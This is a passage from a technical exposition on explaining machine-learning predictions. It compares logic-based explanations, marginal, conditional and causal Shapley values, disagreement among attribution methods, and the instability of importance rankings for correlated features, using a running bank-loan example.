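The computer scientist Joao Marques-Silva and his colleagues instead use logic to find which features were enough to produce the decision. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines two kinds of explanation. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose present values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation is a set of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction while the rest stay fixed. Both sets are minimal, meaning that they would lose this property if any feature were removed, but one prediction can have several explanations of different sizes.

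Suppose that the bank lends only to people who earn up to $100,000. At a debt ratio of 0.45 with three late payments, the original formula gives a log-odds of 0.8 − 0.02 × income. Even at $100,000 this is −1.2, a risk of 23%, so the bank refuses. The debt ratio and the late payments together therefore form an abductive explanation, and the bank could write:

> With a debt ratio of 0.45 and three late payments, we would have refused your application at any income up to $100,000.

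Neither the debt ratio nor the late payments guarantee the denial alone. With the applicant's other values fixed, a low enough debt ratio would lead to approval, and so would a record with no late payments, so each feature is a contrastive explanation by itself. Every abductive explanation contains at least one feature from each contrastive explanation. In this theory, a feature is irrelevant if it appears in no abductive explanation, as is the case for income here. If the bank also lent to people earning $200,000, income could change the decision and would become relevant. The guarantee therefore depends on which inputs the analyst counts as possible, including combinations that no real applicant has.

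Such guarantees range from easy to impractical to compute, depending on the model. Marques-Silva (2026) reports in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* that fast algorithms exist for decision trees. For random forests and boosted trees, the problem is hard in theory, but programs that search for logical contradictions solve it efficiently in practice. In his summary of progress up to 2022, computing guarantees for neural networks was still impractical. Checking the guarantee only against a sample of inputs, such as the training data, is fast for any model. But it weakens the result, since a set of features can pass just because few rows in the sample share the applicant's values.

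### A deciding feature with a Shapley value of zero

Marques-Silva and his colleagues also use these definitions to criticize Shapley values. Létoffé and colleagues give a case with two yes-or-no features. The model outputs 1 whenever the first feature is 1. If the first feature is 0, the output is 1.5 when the second feature is 1 and −0.5 when it is 0. For an input with both features equal to 1, the output is 1, and the first feature alone guarantees it. If all four inputs are equally likely, the average outputs are:

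| Features kept at 1 | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| First | 1 |
| Second | 1.25 |
| Both | 1 |

The first feature adds 0.25 when it comes first and subtracts 0.25 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is zero. The second feature adds 0.5 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. A ranking by Shapley value would therefore put the second feature, which is irrelevant, above the first, which fixes the output. The Shapley axioms permit this because the dummy axiom only requires that a feature that adds nothing in any order gets a value of zero. A feature that does matter may also get zero.

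*Explainability is Not a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2024) describes a college that uses a model to predict how many extracurricular activities each student will join. The model predicts one activity for every honors student. For an honors student in the sciences from an urban household, honors status gets a Shapley value of zero, the urban household gets 0.083 and the field of study gets −0.5. If the college lowers the predictions for non-honors students in the arts from 4 and 7 activities to 2 and 3, the Shapley value of honors status rises to 0.278 and it becomes the most important feature, even though the model still predicts one activity for every honors student.

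Marques-Silva and Huang checked every possible yes-or-no function of four yes-or-no features. In about 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. That percentage overstates how common the problem is, because a function counts even if only one of its 16 inputs is affected. Marques-Silva counts about 105,000 such cases among roughly a million pairs of function and input, or about one in ten.

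### The corrected score

Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but replace the value function. A set of features is worth 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. A feature's score is then the share of all feature orderings in which adding it completes the guarantee. Some measures of voting power similarly count how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. In the two-feature case, the first feature gets 1 and the second gets 0. For the loan applicant, the debt ratio and the late payments get 1/2 each and income gets 0. A feature's score is zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

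The new scores measure something narrower than the old ones. They add up to 1, so they no longer divide the gap between the applicant's risk and the average. They are never negative, so they don't show which features counted in the applicant's favor. For a numerical output such as a risk of 46%, the analyst must also choose how large a change counts as a different prediction.

A prototype called nuSHAP estimates the corrected scores by checking guarantees against a sample. Létoffé and colleagues compared its rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, measuring overlap among the top five features on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that the rankings are essentially uncorrelated, but average overlap varies widely, from 0.84 on a small iris dataset to 0.05 on an insurance dataset and 0.00 on handwritten digits. Pixel values rarely match exactly across images, so a sample can contradict very few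 candidate guarantees, which may explain part of the result for digits.

Létoffé and colleagues argue that researchers should reassess the main conclusions of the many studies that rely on SHAP, but this goes further than their evidence. They call a score misleading if it disagrees with their definition of relevance, which is whether a feature can help to guarantee the prediction. Income is irrelevant to the refusal in that sense, yet it raises the applicant's score by 0.24 compared with the average applicant. The 0.24 would mislead a reader who takes "important" to mean "able to change the decision", but the zero would mislead one who wants to know how the score came about.

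### When methods disagree

If attribution methods all measured the same thing, they should give similar results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. 22 said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable.

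Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. Agreement varied too much for one average to describe it well. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same positions. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked image patches almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 over single pixels. For a neural network that predicted criminal-risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants.

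Some of this disagreement follows from the formulas. On tabular data, gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with a method that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures slopes, and the second multiplies slopes by how far a feature is from zero or from a baseline, so a feature with a steep slope and a value near the baseline ranks high with the first pair and low with the second.

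Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 practitioners and researchers. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or said they didn't know how to choose. They chose KernelSHAP in about two-thirds of the disagreements in which it appeared, although nothing in the task showed that it was right.

Later research has traced the disagreements to more specific causes. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes them to how a method fills in absent features and how it treats features that act together, and it searches for regions of the data where the explanations agree. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies flood detection in satellite radar images, adds that when one method gives different explanations under different baselines, each baseline may suit a different scientific question.

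Explanations can also disagree from one model to another. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets and found that explanations of models with identical predictions credited different features in more than a third of cases. Explanations of tree-based and linear models differed systematically, whether the researchers used SHAP or LIME. Each explanation may be true of its own model, but a bank could change the reasons it gives an applicant by switching to a model that makes the same decisions. Asking a definite question does not remove this problem, because two models that agree on every past applicant can still respond differently when an applicant's details are changed.

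### What defenders of attribution reply

Defenders can accept the theorem and still dispute how much it matters. It is a worst-case result, because specificity and sensitivity are defined as the lowest values over every model that fits a hypothesis, including models built to fool the test. Bilodeau and colleagues answer that ordinary statistical tests are also judged by their worst case. But a bank has one model, trained on real loans, and if the bank knows that the model's predicted risk never falls as the debt ratio rises, it can rule out model B. The theorem does not apply in that case, because such knowledge violates its second assumption. In the experiments, training a network on real data was not enough to rescue SHAP, so the bank would have to build the restriction into the model or verify that it holds.

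Attributions were also never meant to be derivatives. If they have meaning only relative to a baseline, as Sarpong and Commey argue, the attribution of −0.75 for f(x) = x² − x is correct but answers a different question from the one in the example. This defends the mathematics, but not much of how people use attributions in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a *Nature* paper on cancer trials, where Liu and colleagues concluded from Shapley values near zero that a rule for admitting patients had no effect on the survival results. That is a claim about what would happen without the rule, and effects that cancel out can also produce a value near zero.

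The critics have most trouble answering the reply that people often don't know what to ask the model. Nobody would have thought to test the newsgroup classifier for the word "Posting" or the question-sorting network for the name "charles", but attributions exposed both faults. Testing every feature separately is easy for a loan model with three inputs, but testing every combination of words in a long text is impossible. An analyst can use attributions to find suspicious features and then query the model about each one to catch false alarms. But a feature with a low attribution may still have a large effect, so an auditor who wants to show that a model doesn't use age has to vary age and watch the output.

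## What it means to leave out a correlated feature

Varying one feature while holding the others fixed is harder to justify when features are correlated, because the altered inputs may describe an applicant who could not exist. This problem arises constantly with Shapley values, because an analyst has to fill in values for the features treated as unknown. The two usual ways of filling them in agree when features are independent but can disagree when they are correlated, even for a very simple model.

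### Two ways to fill the gap

Suppose the bank's risk score is f = x₁, where x₁ is the applicant's debt ratio. The bank also records card use, x₂, which is the share of the credit card limit that the applicant has borrowed, but the model does not use it. Both features are measured in standard deviations above the average, and each follows a bell curve (a standard normal distribution). Their correlation is r.

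If the analyst knows the debt ratio, the score is x₁ regardless of card use. If the analyst knows neither feature, the average score is 0. The two methods differ only when the analyst knows just the card use. The marginal method then averages the debt ratio over all applicants, which gives 0. The conditional method averages it only over applicants with the same card use, which gives r·x₂.

| Features known | Marginal | Conditional |
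|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Debt ratio | x₁ | x₁ |
| Card use | 0 | r·x₂ |
| Both | x₁ | x₁ |

The Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over the two possible orders. With the marginal method, the debt ratio adds x₁ in either order and card use adds nothing, so the attributions are x₁ and 0. With the conditional method, they are

debt ratio: ½ (x₁ − 0) + ½ (x₁ − r·x₂) = x₁ − r·x₂/2

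card use: ½ (r·x₂ − 0) + ½ (x₁ − x₁) = r·x₂/2

When r = 0.8, an applicant one standard deviation above average on both features has marginal Shapley values of 1 for the debt ratio and 0 for card use, and conditional values of 0.6 and 0.4. An applicant with the same card use but an average debt ratio gets an average score. Both marginal values are then 0, while the conditional values are −0.4 for the debt ratio and +0.4 for card use. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives general formulas for a linear model with two features, which reduce to these when the model ignores the second feature.

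People use the name SHAP for both the conditional and the marginal method. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional method, but their software approximated them with marginal values because conditional averages are hard to estimate. Researchers have since disagreed about whether the definition or the approximation was the mistake.

### Why an unused feature should get zero

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal method, which had been treated as an approximation, is the correct one. They distinguish an applicant's real debt ratio from the number entered into the model. Taking on more debt may also change a person's card use, but changing one of the model's inputs leaves the others unchanged. To measure an input's effect, the analyst should therefore set it to the applicant's value and keep the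 distribution of the other inputs as it was, as the marginal method does. This is an intervention in the sense of causal inference, but it requires no knowledge of how debt and card use affect each other, because the only causal relationship involved is the one between the model's inputs and its output.

Giving 0.4 to card use does not formally break the dummy axiom, which requires that a feature that adds nothing gets zero. The axiom applies to the value function, and learning the card use moves the conditional average from 0 to 0.8. But as Janzing and colleagues point out, people who read the explanation care whether the model depends on card use, and this model does not.

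Sundararajan and Najmi make the same objection in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* and show the problem on real data. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. The model used only three of the ten available features, but the conditional method also gave credit to the other seven. In a fairness review, an auditor could wrongly conclude from such a result that a model uses a protected feature.

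They also found that the conditional method is fragile when data are sparse. Suppose no past applicant has exactly the same income, debt ratio or card use as this applicant. Any one of these values then singles out the applicant, so whichever feature comes first gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every feature an equal share. The analyst can avoid this by also counting near matches, but the attributions then depend on how close a match has to be.

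Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, add that conditional values change when the same information is recorded twice. Suppose the bank's records contain a second, identical column for card use. At least one of the two columns now comes before the debt ratio in two-thirds of the orders, whereas the single column did so in half. The debt ratio's share falls from 0.6 to 0.47, and each copy of card use gets 0.27. The two copies together now get more credit than the debt ratio, even though the debt ratio is the only feature the model uses.

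### Why the model should not be run on impossible applicants

The marginal method has a different weakness, which is that it can combine feature values that cannot occur together. Suppose that the bank adds monthly debt payments to its inputs. To calculate a marginal Shapley value for the refused applicant, the analyst may keep the monthly pay of $4,000 and the debt payments of $1,800 but take a debt ratio of 0.10 from someone else. Nobody can have this combination, because payments of $1,800 on pay of $4,000 give a ratio of 0.45. Other combinations are impossible because of the law, as in Rozenfeld's example of a person under 16 with a driver's license.

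The model still produces a number for such an applicant, but nothing in its training data determined what that number should be. The marginal method averages these arbitrary outputs into the explanation. Because these outputs never affect a real decision, someone could also alter them to manipulate the explanations without changing the decisions.

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) tested how often this produces a wrong explanation. They generated 10,000 artificial data points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all the features were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the first five features followed the opposite value from the rest. A model learned to detect these outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation had to give the five largest Shapley values to the first five features. The marginal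 values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional values failed far less often. The marginal method combined features from points with different hidden values, which created new outliers during the calculation.

The choice between marginal and conditional values can also reverse an explanation in lending. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) studied a boosted-tree model that predicts mortgage default from 28 summaries of customers' account activity, such as the average balance and its variability. They divided the features into 12 groups by correlation and compared KernelSHAP, which computes marginal values, with their own estimates of the conditional values. For one customer, the same group raised the predicted risk the most according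 to the conditional estimates and lowered it the most according to KernelSHAP.

Aas and colleagues consider the conditional explanation more trustworthy because their method was more accurate in simulations. In one with ten features, the best version had an average error of 0.20, compared with 1.18 for KernelSHAP. But they measured error as the distance from the exact conditional values, so a marginal method could not have scored better. Janzing and colleagues' simulations, which favored the marginal method, have the same flaw. They took the correct answer to be each feature's weight times its distance from the average, which is the marginal value for a linear model. The outlier experiment is better evidence because the researchers knew the correct answer from how they had built the data. It shows that marginal values can mislead when a model detects broken correlations, though many models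 don't do this.

### Choosing by purpose

Chen and colleagues tried to settle the dispute by asking what the explanation is for. They recommend marginal values for explaining a model and conditional values for learning about the data, and support this with three tests.

The first test used data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending website. The researchers predicted default with a logistic regression and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value. They then replaced up to ten features with their averages, in order of rank, and recorded the change in the predicted log-odds. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. However, in a linear model the marginal Shapley value is exactly the change from setting a feature to its average, so no other ranking could have done better. The test also relies on the assumption that an applicant can change each feature separately,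 which is not true of income and the debt ratio.

The second test used health records of 25,535 people to predict who would die within five years. The linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index (BMI). The marginal method gave BMI zero credit. The conditional method gave it some credit and reduced the credit of the other features, because BMI is correlated with them. Chen and colleagues suggest that an auditor could use the conditional method to find out whether a model depends indirectly on a feature that its developers excluded, such as sex. They concede that there are other ways to find such proxies, such as checking the correlations directly.

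For the third test, the researchers took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukemia patients, picked 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then trained a lasso, a linear model that uses as few features as possible and therefore tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values. But marginal values gave similar results when the researchers switched to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. The conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop, whereas fitting the elastic net took seconds. Much of the advantage of conditional values in this test therefore came from compensating for an unsuitable model.

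Frye and colleagues give a more general reason to use conditional values to study data. If a model predicts the true probability of an outcome, its conditional average for a set of known features is the probability of the outcome given those features alone. The Shapley values then measure how much each feature helps to predict the outcome. They checked this on a survey in which ten yes-or-no answers about drug use predicted whether someone had taken LSD. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 possible sets of answers and calculated how much accuracy each answer added. The results agreed with the conditional values of a single model that used all ten answers.

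Rozenfeld, of the bank Capital One, thinks the conditional method is unsound for any purpose because it treats correlation as causation. He shows that, with two features, its values are the averages of the attributions under two causal assumptions. If the debt ratio determines card use, the debt ratio gets 1 and card use gets 0. If card use determines the debt ratio, the debt ratio gets 0.2 and card use gets 0.8. The averages are the conditional values, 0.6 for the debt ratio and 0.4 for card use. But the correlation may have another source, such as a job loss that raises both.

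The objection is strong if readers take the values as causes, but they can also take them as statements about information. Someone who knew only the applicant's card use should expect a score of 0.8. Sarpong and Commey accept this second reading and call conditional values the natural measure of predictive importance. A refused applicant, however, is likely to take "card use +0.4" as a reason for the refusal, although it was not. For a bank that has to explain its own decisions, the marginal value is the better choice, provided the bank checks how much the result depends on impossible applicants.

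Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, propose reporting both kinds of influence. They imagine a court that predicts reoffending from a person's criminal record alone, in a population where the record is correlated with race. A defendant needs to see that the model does not use race. They also imagine a hospital that predicts heart attacks from heart rate alone. Obesity should arguably get some credit in that case, because losing weight may lower a patient's heart rate and so their predicted risk.

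To serve both readers, they split each conditional value into a direct part and an indirect part, which comes from what the feature reveals about other features. In the loan example, the 0.4 for card use is entirely indirect and the 0.6 for the debt ratio is entirely direct. The applicant can tell from this that the model does not rely on card use. The split does not recover the marginal values, though, since the direct part for the debt ratio is 0.6 and its marginal value is 1. The hospital example also works only if losing weight lowers heart rate, which a correlation between the two cannot establish.

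### Adding causal knowledge

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, replace the correlation with a causal assumption. Their value function is

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

where S is the set of known features and "do" again marks an intervention. Janzing and colleagues use the same notation for changing the model's inputs. Heskes and colleagues apply it to the features in the world, so that setting one feature also changes whatever it causes.

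An earlier proposal, *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), keeps the conditional averages and changes the orders instead. It can restrict the calculation to orders in which causes come before their effects, which gives up the symmetry axiom. For the applicant with x₁ = x₂ = 1 and r = 0.8, the four methods give these values for the debt ratio and card use:

| Source of the correlation | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric |
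|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card use affects the debt ratio | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| The debt ratio affects card use | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Something else affects both | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| Each affects the other | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 |

The marginal and conditional columns never change, because neither method depends on the source of the correlation. The causal method credits card use only if changing card use would change the debt ratio. The asymmetric method cannot distinguish the last two rows, so it credits card use even when a third factor causes the correlation.

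Heskes and colleagues argue that the marginal method misses a feature's indirect effects, which people expect an explanation to include. Suppose a model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone. The marginal explanations are identical for a fall day and a winter day that are both 13°C, even though 13°C is cool for fall and warm for winter. The causal method can credit the season for its effect on temperature.

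When one feature does cause another, researchers must still choose between the causal and asymmetric methods. In the first row of the table, the asymmetric method gives card use the full 0.8 because it is the root cause, while the causal method gives it half of that. Heskes and colleagues cite psychological theories that support each answer. They also show that a causal link with no strength can change the asymmetric method's results. For example, when a model predicts whether two coin tosses differ and they do, each toss gets 1/4. If the analyst merely declares that the first toss comes before the second, the asymmetric method gives the first 0 and the second 1/2.

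All these methods require knowledge that a bank may lack. Users of *shapr* (2025), a software package that calculates both kinds of value, must put the features in causal order, individually or in groups. For causal Shapley values, they must also say whether hidden factors affect the features in each group. *Causal SHAP* (2025) tries to learn the causal relationships from the data. It uses statistical tests to find which features are directly connected, then estimates the strength of each connection. But the same data often fit several causal diagrams, and any error in the diagram carries over to the explanation.

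Even with the right diagram, a causal Shapley value describes a feature's effect on the prediction, not on the outcome. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) works through a chain in which X affects M and M affects Y. Suppose a model predicts M from X and Y, which is like predicting default from income and a call from a debt collector. When all three equal 1, the prediction is 1, compared with an average of 0.5. If the analyst knows only that Y is 1, the conditional average is 0.889, because a high Y suggests a high X. The causal average is 0.75, because setting Y to 1 would not change X. The Shapley value of Y is 0.19 with the conditional method and 0.125 with the causal one. The causal method removes the credit Y gets for being informative about X, but Y still gets credit because the model uses it, even though changing Y would not change M.

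### The cost of staying close to real data

Marginal values are easy to estimate, because the analyst only needs a set of past records to sample from. Conditional values require a separate distribution for each of the 2^d sets of known features. Nobody has data on enough applicants to estimate each of these directly, so every practical method adds assumptions.

Aas and colleagues tried several ways to estimate the conditional distributions. The simplest assumes that the features follow a multivariate bell curve, which makes every conditional distribution easy to calculate. Another gives more weight to past records that resemble the applicant on the known features. The second method worked better when few features were known and the first when many were, so they recommend combining the two. They also tested TreeSHAP, whose original version was supposed to account for some of the correlation,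 but it did no better than KernelSHAP in the ten-feature simulation.

Frye and colleagues train neural networks instead. One approach learns to generate realistic values for the missing features. The other trains a separate model to take inputs with missing features and predict the average output of the model being explained, without generating values. The second approach is faster and more stable, but the separate model can be used to explain only the model it was built for. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) object that the separate model can be even harder to train than the model it helps explain.

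*Corr-SHAP* (El Hamdi, Charaabi and colleagues, 2026) aims to match the speed of KernelSHAP. It assumes that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution and, by default, replaces absent features with their expected values instead of averaging over many possibilities. It also samples fewer sets of highly correlated features and corrects for this afterwards. The researchers report more stable feature rankings on medical datasets with 8 and 13 features. Using a single expected value is exact for a linear model but not for boosted trees, whose output can jump when a feature changes slightly. The researchers also cite close agreement with KernelSHAP as a sign of accuracy, which is odd for a method meant to correct KernelSHAP's treatment of correlation.

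Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise between the marginal and conditional methods, called ManifoldShap. It fills in the absent features as the marginal method does, but discards any combination that falls outside a region of realistic inputs. In practice, this requires training a second model to recognize that region. ManifoldShap is less sensitive to correlation than the conditional method, and its results don't depend on how the original model behaves on impossible applicants.

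But it can still give an unused feature a nonzero score. Suppose the analyst in the loan example counts applicants as realistic if they fall inside the ellipse that contains 95% of people. If the analyst knows only that card use is 1, the realistic debt ratios run from about −0.5 to 2.1, and the borrowed ratios within this range average 0.44. Card use therefore gets 0.22, about halfway between the marginal and conditional answers. A smaller region would give it more credit, so the explanation depends partly on how the analyst defines "realistic".

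Some analysts instead draw each absent feature separately, which also breaks the correlations among those features. This creates even more impossible applicants, but the fraud analysts studied by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues rated this version the clearest.

### Credit for a feature unrelated to the outcome

A model can also make good use of a feature that is unrelated to the outcome. Suppose that the bank wants to estimate an applicant's pay from bank statements. The statements show total deposits, x₁ = s + d, where s is the pay and d is the transfers from the applicant's other accounts. They also list the transfers separately, as x₂ = d. The model f = x₁ − x₂ recovers the pay exactly.

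Transfers are a suppressor variable here. They don't predict pay on their own, but including them improves the prediction by removing an irrelevant part of the deposits. Suppose pay and transfers are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of $1,000, and all amounts are in thousands of dollars above or below the average. An analyst who knows only the deposits, x₁, would expect pay of x₁/2, since pay and transfers are equally likely to account for a high total.

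| Features known | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Deposits | x₁ | x₁/2 |
| Transfers | −x₂ | 0 |
| Both | x₁ − x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |

The marginal Shapley values are x₁ for deposits and −x₂ for transfers. The conditional value for transfers is ½ (x₁ − x₂ − x₁/2) = x₁/4 − x₂/2, and deposits get the rest. For an applicant with average pay and transfers $1,000 above average, x₁ = x₂ = 1, and the model correctly predicts average pay. The marginal values are then +$1,000 for deposits and −$1,000 for transfers, and the conditional values are +$250 and −$250. A reader could easily conclude from either explanation that people who make more transfers tend to earn less, which is false.

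Many other methods also give credit to suppressors. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that LIME, SHAP, permutation importance and several methods for neural networks all failed to rule them out in simulations. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues derived formulas for a classification problem with two features and showed that most of the popular methods they studied must credit the suppressor when the noise in the features is correlated. According to the 2021 study, it is hard to say how often suppressors matter in practice.

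For this reason, Haufe and colleagues, in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), doubt that such methods serve their intended purposes. A developer may suspect a fault when an explanation highlights a feature that experts consider irrelevant, even though the model is using it correctly. A counterfactual explanation may recommend changing a suppressor, which would change the prediction but not the outcome. These are real risks, but giving transfers zero credit would also be misleading, because without them the model could no longer separate pay from transfers. The credit describes the model correctly, but it would be a mistake to read it as a description of people's pay.

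### Reading Shapley values as effects in the world

Researchers often make this mistake. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, searched more than 700 business papers that cited SHAP or LIME and found 150 that had used one of them to explain a model. Of these, 42% drew conclusions about the data instead of the model. Some claimed that a feature has a positive or negative effect on the outcome, and others ranked features by how much they matter in reality. One paper used SHAP values to tell hotel managers what drives guest satisfaction.

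Ragodos and colleagues tested such inferences on simulated data in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the features, so they knew every true effect. The explanations often showed even the direction of an effect incorrectly, and they became less accurate as the number of features grew. This happened even when the model was accurate and had all the relevant features, and those features were independent. Correlation between features made the explanations less accurate.

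Part of the reason is that a Shapley value combines a feature's effect with how far the feature's value is from the average. In the bank's original formula, late payments get an attribution of +1.00 for someone with three, zero for someone with one (the average) and −0.50 for someone with none. Yet another late payment would add 0.5 to the log-odds for all three people. Dividing the attribution by the distance from the average recovers this effect (1.00 / (3 − 1) = 0.5). Ragodos and colleagues found that this correction helped, as did averaging the explanations of several accurate models.

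Neither correction solves the problem. Dividing the conditional value for card use by its distance from the average still gives 0.4 for a feature the model does not use. Dividing the marginal value for transfers gives −1, which matches the model's weight but is not an effect of transfers on pay. Ragodos and colleagues therefore recommend using such explanations to propose hypotheses about the world, and testing those hypotheses with other methods.

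## Whether correlated features can be ranked

Some of the business papers that Ragodos and colleagues criticized only ranked features by importance. When features are correlated, equally good models can rank them differently, so the reported ranking can depend on which model the analyst happened to train. Rankings have this problem even though they only need to get the order right, which makes them seem safer than estimated effects.

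### Models that predict alike and rank differently

Suppose the bank buys each applicant's number of late payments from two credit bureaus, and the two records always match. Let x₁ and x₂ be the two copies, both measured in standard deviations above the average, and suppose the best risk score is twice that value. The models 2·x₁, 2·x₂ and x₁ + x₂ all give every applicant this score, so no test on real applicants can show which is best. But the first model uses only x₁, the second uses only x₂, and the third uses both equally. An importance ranking can therefore put either bureau's record first or report a tie, depending on which model the bank uses.

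Such equally good models belong to the same Rashomon set, which *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines as

R(ε) = { f in F : expected loss of f ≤ expected loss of f_ref + ε }

where F is the type of model under consideration, f_ref is a reference model, and ε is the extra error that the analyst will tolerate. The name comes from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *VAR* (2025) traces the idea to the statistician Leo Breiman, and cites theoretical work showing that noisy data lead to large Rashomon sets and that finite data make several indistinguishably good models inevitable. Exact duplicates are therefore only the extreme case.

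An analyst can report how a feature's importance varies over the whole set of good models. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) lists every good small tree and finds each feature's lowest and highest importance. A feature matters in every good model if its minimum is high, and in none if its maximum is low. In the duplicate example, each bureau's record has a minimum of zero because some good model leaves it out. The ranges show that neither record is essential, but they do not rank the two.

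Using more than one model can change a ranking considerably. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) ranked features by how much worse the trees performed without them, using the single best tree, the best 100 and the best 10,000. On the "bank" dataset, the ranking from the best tree had a correlation of −0.22 with the ranking from 10,000 trees. The ranking from 100 trees had a correlation of 0.64 with the ranking from 10,000, and the top five features were the same.

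### The impossibility theorem

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated features can have three properties at once:

- Faithful: if a model gives one feature more importance than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. (In the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, "complete" meant that attributions add up to a total.)

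The proof needs two models that disagree, such as 2·x₁ and 2·x₂. A complete ranking must rank one feature higher, say x₁. If the ranking is stable, x₁ must also be higher when the bank's model is 2·x₂. But a ranking faithful to 2·x₂ puts x₂ higher, which is a contradiction. Ranking x₂ higher at the start leads to the same contradiction with 2·x₁.

The core theorem assumes only that, for any two features in a correlated group, the first is more important in some model and the second is more important in another. It does not depend on Shapley values or on any particular type of model, and the two models need not be accurate. On its own, then, the theorem shows little more than that one ranking cannot match two conflicting rankings. Caraker and colleagues call the proof deliberately simple and devote most of their argument to why good models will conflict.

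That argument depends on symmetry. Suppose swapping the columns for two features, x₁ and x₂, would leave the pattern of the data unchanged. If a trained model relies more on x₁, swapping its two inputs gives an equally accurate model that relies more on x₂. A training procedure with no built-in preference for either feature is equally likely to produce either model, so any fixed ranking of the pair will be wrong for half of the models.

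The swap works because the features are equally important, and it would work even if they were independent. Correlation matters because it makes small differences in importance harder to detect. In a linear regression with two standardized features, the variance of the estimated difference between their weights is at least

2σ² / (n(1 − r))

where σ² is the variance of the noise, n is the number of cases and r is the correlation. At r = 0.9 this is ten times as large as for independent features. Features whose importance differs clearly can still keep their order. In a standard breast cancer dataset, two measurements of cell size with a correlation of 0.98 changed places in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but different importance, did so in only 2%. Caraker and colleagues also tested loans from LendingClub, where an applicant's age and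 length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86. Neither this pair nor the two other correlated pairs had an unstable order, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important.

It is uncertain how much the effects of two correlated features must differ before the features can be ranked reliably. In one simulation at r = 0.9, two features whose effects differed by 0.2 swapped ranks 48% of the time. In another with the same correlation and difference (weights of 1.1 and 0.9), the features never swapped ranks. Switching from marginal to conditional Shapley values does not help when the features have equal effects and the same position among the causes of the outcome, because the symmetry argument applies to both kinds of Shapley value.

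### How unequal the credit becomes

The theorem shows that rankings can conflict, but not by how much. Caraker and colleagues add estimates for particular types of model. For boosted trees, they argue that whichever of two correlated features the first tree happens to use gains a lasting advantage. Once the model has used that feature, only a share 1 − r² of the other feature's variation is still new information. If later trees divide their splits accordingly, and importance is proportional to the number of splits, the ratio of the two features' importance is

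1 / (1 − r²)

If two equally useful features have a correlation of r = 0.8, the model would split on the favored one about 2.8 times as often as the other. Out of 100 splits on the two features, the favored one would get about 74 and the other 26.

Caraker and colleagues used the proof-checking program Lean to verify that this ratio follows from their assumptions. The program cannot check whether real boosting software satisfies those assumptions, and the researchers' own measurements suggest that it does so only roughly:

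| Correlation | Predicted ratio | Measured, one split per tree | Measured, depth 3 | Measured, depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 |
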